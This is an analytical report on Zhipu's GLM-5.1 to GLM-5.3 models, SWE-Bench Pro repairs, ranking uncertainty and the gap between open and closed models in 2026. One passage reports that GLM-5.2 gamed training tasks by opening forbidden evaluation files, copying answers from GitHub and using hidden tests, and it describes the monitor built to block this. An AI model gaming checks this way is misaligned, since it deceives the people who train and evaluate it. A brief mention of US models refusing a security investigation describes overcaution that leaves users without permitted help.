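| Inkling | | 89.9 | 56.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.8 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

The four models with both scores gained between 22 and 31 points. Part of the gain comes from discarding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 472 tasks in the original set, or 64.6 percent. Even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would raise its score only to 472 out of 642, or 73.5 percent. The other 22 points must come from repaired tasks and from differences in how OpenAI and Scale ran the model.

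Repairs raise scores in two ways. In the first, the agent's work was already correct and only the grade changes. One flipt task required changes to a settings file that the hidden tests also modify. When an agent edited the file, as every correct solution did, the old grading software couldn't install the tests and recorded a failure. This fault caused a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail on the original set, and none after the repair.

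Better instructions can also lead the agent to write a different program. Once the vuls instructions said to drop the ".app" ending, five systems solved a task that no configuration had solved before. The V2 team looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which no earlier configuration had solved. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18.

Some repairs corrected faults that had made tasks too easy. Scale removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests, some of which had let incomplete work pass, and deleted hints from 18 sets of instructions. The instructions for one task, from the email service Tutanota, had specified which block of code to change, but now describe only how the program should behave. But Scale fixed many more faults that had made correct work fail.

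The high scores are imperfect evidence of skill. The fixes were public before the models were trained, and blocking access during the test doesn't remove what a model has memorized. Scale also used the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks, so it may have removed undeserved failures more thoroughly for those models than for others. The 39 tasks found only this way are equal to about 6 percent of V2.

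Because so many scores were near 100, Scale also selected a hard set of 51 tasks. A task qualified if at least two of five model families had failed it, and experts then removed three of the 54 candidates. The hard set separates some models that the full set does not. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30. Scale edited the instructions for 39 of the 51 tasks after choosing them, so unclear wording may be part of why models had failed them.

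### What this means for the April ranking

In April, GLM-5.1 led GPT-5.4 by five tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 by eight. Errors in the tests would not change that order if they affected all the models equally. Suppose a model really solves a share q of the tasks, and the tests reject 24 percent of correct patches and accept 8.5 percent of wrong ones, as Datacurve estimated. Its score will then be

score = 0.76q + 0.085(1 − q) = 0.085 + 0.675q

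GLM-5.1's score of 58.4 would correspond to a true success rate of 73.9 percent, and GPT-5.4's score of 57.7 would correspond to 72.9 percent. GLM-5.1's lead would grow from 0.7 points to 1.0.

However, the order would reverse if the tests rejected 25 percent of GPT-5.4's correct patches instead of 24. GPT-5.4's true success rate would then be 74.0 percent, slightly above GLM-5.1's.

With 200 faulty tasks, GLM-5.1 could have gained its whole five-task lead over GPT-5.4 by passing an extra 2.5 percent of them, and its lead over Claude by passing an extra 4 percent. If two equally good models each had a 50 percent chance of passing each faulty task, independently of the other, those tasks alone would typically put one model about ten tasks ahead.

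These faults probably affect some agents more than others. An agent that follows instructions literally will do badly when the prompt is misleading, while one that has memorized the project may pass anyway. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost those 44 runs to a grading fault triggered when an agent updates sample files along with the code, as good programmers often do. GLM-5.1 may have lost tasks the same way, in which case the April score understates its ability, but nobody has published the records needed to check.

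A small lead on the original set can be weak evidence that a model is better. Four models have scores on both sets. On the original, 1.6 points separated first from last, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was first. On V2, the gap was 8.3 points and Haiku was last. The repairs may not be the only cause of the change. Scale ran Haiku in mini-swe-agent, which stops any command after 30 seconds, but ran the other three in their developers' own coding tools.

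Small leads aren't meaningful even on the repaired tasks. GLM-5.3 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on V2 by a single task. When the V2 team ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each, the choice of model explained only 2.7 percent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. The task explained 32 percent, and most of the rest was not explained by the task, the model or the harness.

Two models can also switch places on another set of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 14 more V2 tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested both on 100 new tasks that engineers had written for codebases they knew. Fable scored 46.5 percent and Astra 63.7 percent, with partial credit for incomplete work. The two benchmarks test somewhat different skills, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that the best models found difficult.

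A rerun of GLM-5.1 and its April rivals on V2 would help, but none has turned up. Scale's results include GLM-5.3 but neither GLM-5.1 nor any other model from Zhipu's April table. In its summary of *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Scale's paper reports results for one unnamed model. GLM-5.1's weights and the V2 tasks are public, so anyone with enough hardware could test the model on them.

The closest substitute is CodeAgentBench's independent run on 151 of the original, unrepaired tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30.0 percent of its attempts and GLM-5.1 in 24.3 percent, whereas Zhipu had reported GLM-5.1 ahead. GPT-5.4 solved 55 tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 45 for GLM-5.1. But GPT-5.4 ran in Codex and GLM-5.1 in OpenCode, and a gap of ten tasks out of 151 could be due to chance.

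The same run also gives some support to the April scores. GLM-5.1 finished ahead of Qwen3.6-Plus (21.0 percent) and MiniMax M2.7 (16.8), the same order as in Zhipu's table. This evidence is modest because any fault that favored GLM-5.1 in April could have favored it again on the same kind of task.

Large gaps are much harder to attribute to faulty tasks. Claude Mythos Preview passed about 142 more tasks than GLM-5.1 in April. For 200 faulty tasks alone to produce that lead, GLM-5.1 would have had to fail nearly three-quarters of them. Faulty tasks could more easily explain GLM-5.1's 24-task gain over GLM-5, but the two models share an architecture and much of their training, so the faults probably affected them similarly.

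The V2 team makes a related argument for continuing to use its benchmark. It considers small differences among the best systems meaningless, because those systems fail fewer than 1 percent of the tasks, but says that cheaper and smaller models still differ by ten points or more. Read the same way, the April table suggests that GLM-5.1 was competitive with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on this kind of work, but the audits leave no basis for saying that it was better.

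## June to December 2026: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and the gap to closed models

Zhipu released two successors to GLM-5.1 within a little over four months of its release. It made GLM-5.2 available on June 13, 2026, and published the weights three days later. GLM-5.3 followed on August 14. Zhipu changed the architecture for GLM-5.2 so that the model could handle much longer sessions. GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with more post-training, and Zhipu probably made GLM-5.1 from GLM-5 the same way.

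### The million-token context and IndexShare

GLM-5.2 can take in up to 1 million tokens, so a harness has to drop or condense a session's history much less often than with GLM-5.1's 200,000. Zhipu conceded in its announcement, quoted by The Decoder, that a window of this size is "easy to claim, but much harder to keep reliable" in real engineering work. According to Wallstreetcn's *GLM-5.2 正式发布*, the company therefore trained the model on long coding-agent sessions covering large programs, automated research, performance tuning and difficult debugging.

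A longer window also increases the computation needed for sparse attention, because the indexer in each layer must score every earlier token before it picks the 2,048 to read. In GLM-5.2, each group of four layers shares one indexer, a design Zhipu calls IndexShare. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* reports that this cuts total computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at the full million-token window.

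GLM-5's published dimensions lead to the same figure. The experts and other weights take about 40 billion multiplications per token, and reading the 2,048 selected tokens takes about 5 billion. Each indexer needs 4,096 multiplications per earlier token (32 queries of 128 numbers), and GLM-5 has one in each of its 78 layers. With n thousand tokens of context and g layers per indexer, the total in billions is roughly

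C = 45 + 0.32 × n / g

| Context | One indexer per layer | One per four layers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 51 | 47 | 1.1× |
| 200,000 tokens | 109 | 61 | 1.8× |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 365 | 125 | 2.9× |

IndexShare therefore does little for short requests. The calculation assumes that GLM-5.2 kept GLM-5's dimensions. Vultr, a cloud company, lists the same numbers of layers, attention heads and experts for GLM-5.3, which shares GLM-5.2's base model.

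Sharing may reduce accuracy, because four layers now have to read the same 2,048 tokens even if one of them would have done better with a different selection. Those tokens are also only 0.2 percent of a full context, compared with 1 percent in GLM-5.1. Zhipu's page gives no scores with and without sharing, so the effect on accuracy is unclear.

IndexShare does not solve the memory problem either. Based on the same dimensions, the attention records for a million-token session need about 95 GB at 16 bits, more than four times as much as for a full GLM-5.1 session. Wallstreetcn reports that memory for these records became one of the main bottlenecks as Zhipu extended the window, along with kernel scheduling and CPU work on the servers. Zhipu also improved the extra layer that drafts upcoming tokens, and the main network now accepts up to 20 percent more tokens per draft.

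### GLM-5.2's scores

Zhipu's figures for the first two tests are percentages. The third row gives the number of completed tasks and comes from a short post, *GLM-5.2 delivers a substantial leap in app development capabilities*.

| Test | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | A closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 58.4 | 62.1 | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.0 | 81.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, 85.0 |
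| App building, out of 70 | 21 | 48 | Claude Fable 5, 56 |

GLM-5.2 solved 27 more of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks than GLM-5.1. That gain is about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent, and some 200 of the tasks are faulty. GLM-5.2 also completed 27 more of the 70 app-building tasks, a gain of about five standard errors. Claude Fable 5 built eight more apps than GLM-5.2, but that lead could be chance.

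The gain on Terminal-Bench is also large. GLM-5.1's April score of 63.5 was on version 2.0 of that test. SWE-Bench Pro, on which Zhipu based its April claim to the lead, shows the smallest improvement of the three.

### FrontierSWE and DeepSWE

By the summer, developers had begun to use newer, longer tests. FrontierSWE gives an agent open-ended projects that take hours or even dozens of hours, such as optimizing a system, building a large program or doing applied machine-learning research. Proximal, the company that runs it, reports a "dominance score", which appears to rank a model against other entrants. If so, GLM-5.2's score of 74.4 isn't the percentage of the work it finished, and it can change when new models are added.

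DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, consists of 113 original tasks. Since they don't come from a project's history, an agent can't look up the published fix. Datacurve introduced the test in May, so Zhipu had little time to train GLM-5.2 for it. The result comes from Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3, which gives scores on version 1.1. The other results in this table are in Wallstreetcn's article:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
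|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 58.0 | |
| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 26.0 | |

GLM-5.2 came close to Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE and on PostTrainBench, which measures how much an agent can improve a small language model by training it on an H100. It was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE and scored half as much on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks include building compilers and complete online services. Wallstreetcn, which was otherwise enthusiastic about the model, called the SWE-Marathon gap real.

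### The "DeepSeek moment" and the charge of benchmark tuning

American programmers and researchers praised GLM-5.2 for its coding ability and low cost. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that some compared its release to that of DeepSeek's R1, the cheap Chinese model that had startled the US industry in January 2025. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used GLM-5.2 all day and called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver".

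GLM-5.2 probably benefited from its timing. It became available one day after Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, its most advanced public model, to comply with a US directive blocking foreign users. This gave programmers outside the United States a new reason to want a model that nobody could withdraw. American models' safety rules also helped Zhipu at least once. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after leading US models had refused to help.

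The main reason for doubt is that developers of open models may tune them to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from spring 2026, compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also noted that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Both findings predate GLM-5.2 and concern open models in general.

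The evidence that GLM-5.2 was tuned for well-known benchmarks is mixed. It was four points behind Opus 4.8 on the well-known Terminal-Bench and 12 behind on the new DeepSWE, as one would expect from some tuning. But DeepSWE might separate good models more widely, and with 113 tasks a gap of 12 points is less than two standard errors. GLM-5.2 also did well on the hacking evaluations that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it level with the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

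According to Wallstreetcn, Zhipu's account of the training says GLM-5.2 cheated on practice tasks more than GLM-5.1 had. It read evaluation files it wasn't supposed to open, copied answers from later versions of the code on GitHub, and found hidden tests and used them to solve the task. It sometimes combined several of these methods.

Zhipu responded with a monitor that checks every tool call. Fixed rules flag suspicious actions, and a language model judges their intent. When the monitor catches the agent cheating, it blocks the action and returns false information. The attempt then continues, because ending it would have made training unstable.

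GLM-5.1 may also have copied some of the fixes behind its 58.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, if it could reach GitHub during the test.

### How Zhipu trained GLM-5.3

ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that Zhipu post-trained GLM-5.3 on simulated developer workstations and used specialized AI agents to build these environments and write programming problems for them. Zhipu said in its announcement, quoted by Constellation Research, that it wanted tasks that looked "less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work".

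Training used slime, the same software as for GLM-5, and a newer method called SAO. SiliconANGLE describes SAO as a form of asynchronous reinforcement learning that speeds up training. SemiAnalysis lists SAO "with compaction" among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Compaction usually means condensing a session's history when it gets too long, so the models were probably trained to continue from a summary. That would be useful for the kind of overnight run Zhipu advertised with GLM-5.1.

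### Coding claims

Zhipu calls GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for coding. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) takes its headline from Zhipu's in-house test, the Z.ai Code Bench. The model card also has results on public tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
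| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| GDPval-AA | 1508 | 1769 | 1682 | 1743 | 1730 |
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |

GLM-5.3 clearly improves on GLM-5.2, scoring more than 20 points higher on DeepSWE, or about three standard errors. Zhipu's claim to lead all open models in coding is weaker, because Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored slightly higher on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE. Those differences are too small to show that Kimi K3 is better, but they don't support Zhipu's claim either. Zhipu's lead on Agents' Last Exam is about one task out of 105.

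GDPval-AA, which covers professional work, is probably the best evidence in the table because Artificial Analysis ran it. GLM-5.3 had the highest rating on it, ahead of both closed models. GLM-5.3 also did well in Scale's own runs on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2.

GLM-5.3 scored 42.5 on version 1.1 of SWE-Marathon. This can't be compared directly with GLM-5.2's 13.0 in June, because the benchmark version changed and Zhipu replaced some automatic anti-cheating checks on one task with a language model's review. Zhipu said the original checks rejected valid work.

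### Hacking ability and the delayed weights

Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company did not intend to make the model so much better at exploiting them. Finding a flaw means showing that a program can fail, while exploiting it means turning that failure into something an attacker can use, such as control of a computer.

GLM-5.3 has the top CyberGym score in Zhipu's table, but its lead over Fable 5 is about ten tasks out of 1,507 and could be due to chance. It was much weaker at exploitation. On ExploitGym's 869 tasks, it succeeded 105 times within two hours and 130 within six, while the best closed model succeeded 216 and 293 times. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, more than double GLM-5.2's result but well below the table's top score of 78.0.

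Zhipu also said the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code about 40 years old. Axios reported that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Zhipu presented this as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Zhipu nevertheless held back the weights for about two weeks to run more safety checks. KrASIA reports that at first only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once they had the weights, so these limits could only delay misuse.

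Zhipu did release the GLM-5.3 weights, but under its own license instead of the MIT license it had used before. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the model under August in a timeline of open-weight releases, which suggests that Zhipu met its two-week schedule or came close, unless the timeline uses the announcement date. Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads of the model in one month.

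An outside test in October used the released GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. The browser's developers publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, each requiring a single click by the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 per release. This is stronger evidence of practical skill than a benchmark score, because the target was real software with over 200 million users.

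Zhipu has also released GLM-5.3 Flash, a sibling that handles images as well as text. GLM-5.3 itself works only with text.

### GLM-5.1 in late 2026

Doubleword stopped accepting requests for GLM-5.1 on October 30, less than seven months after Zhipu published the weights. Doubleword's page, *GLM-5.1*, still ranks the model above 92 percent of those on Artificial Analysis's index. But GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are almost exactly the same size, so a host can serve a better model on the same hardware.

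That leaves most new users little reason to choose GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 is also available under the MIT license. The main exception is a company that has already adapted GLM-5.1 to its own code and doesn't want to repeat the work.

### How far open models are behind

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model at the start of December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over long periods. For each open model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

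Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but by this method the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Epoch AI's method is more lenient because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having plausibly caught up with a past leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average gap from January through May 2026 was four months. It would have been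 six if the open model had needed the higher score outright.

The stricter approach is sensitive to small differences in score. In Epoch's data from May, GLM-5.1 has 149.9 points, just below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. By Raschka's rule, GLM-5.1 was therefore eight months behind on this index, even though Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which scored only slightly lower, had come out less than five months before it. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and scored 151.6 points. It was only five months behind, because the first closed model to reach that score was Gemini 3 Pro in November. A difference of less than two points changed the measured lag by three months, although the uncertainty in each score is much larger than that difference.

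The gap also depends on which ability is tested. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3 was the best open model on October 16, but closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, which developers had little reason to train for.

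These are the main estimates from 2026:

| Source and period | Best open model | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May | Several | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, spring | Several | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, spring | Several | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
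| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

Epoch and Raschka used different indexes and rules, so the drop from four months to three doesn't show that open models are catching up. The two cybersecurity estimates were also made with different methods, so they don't show that open models are falling behind.

Epoch's index allows a rough comparison with April, when GLM-5.1 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model in Epoch's data. In the autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and to Bogaart and colleagues. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on this index, as it does on Raschka's, the best open model is again about eight points behind, this time behind Fable 5.2. The best open and closed models would each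 have gained about 16 points since April.

The gap does narrow for a while after each strong open release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five points on September 1, shortly after GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and noted that it "resets every release cycle". These temporary lows can easily look like a trend. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the recent narrowing in June and predicted that the gap would reach zero on December 3. Raschka measured the gap at 93 days on that same day.
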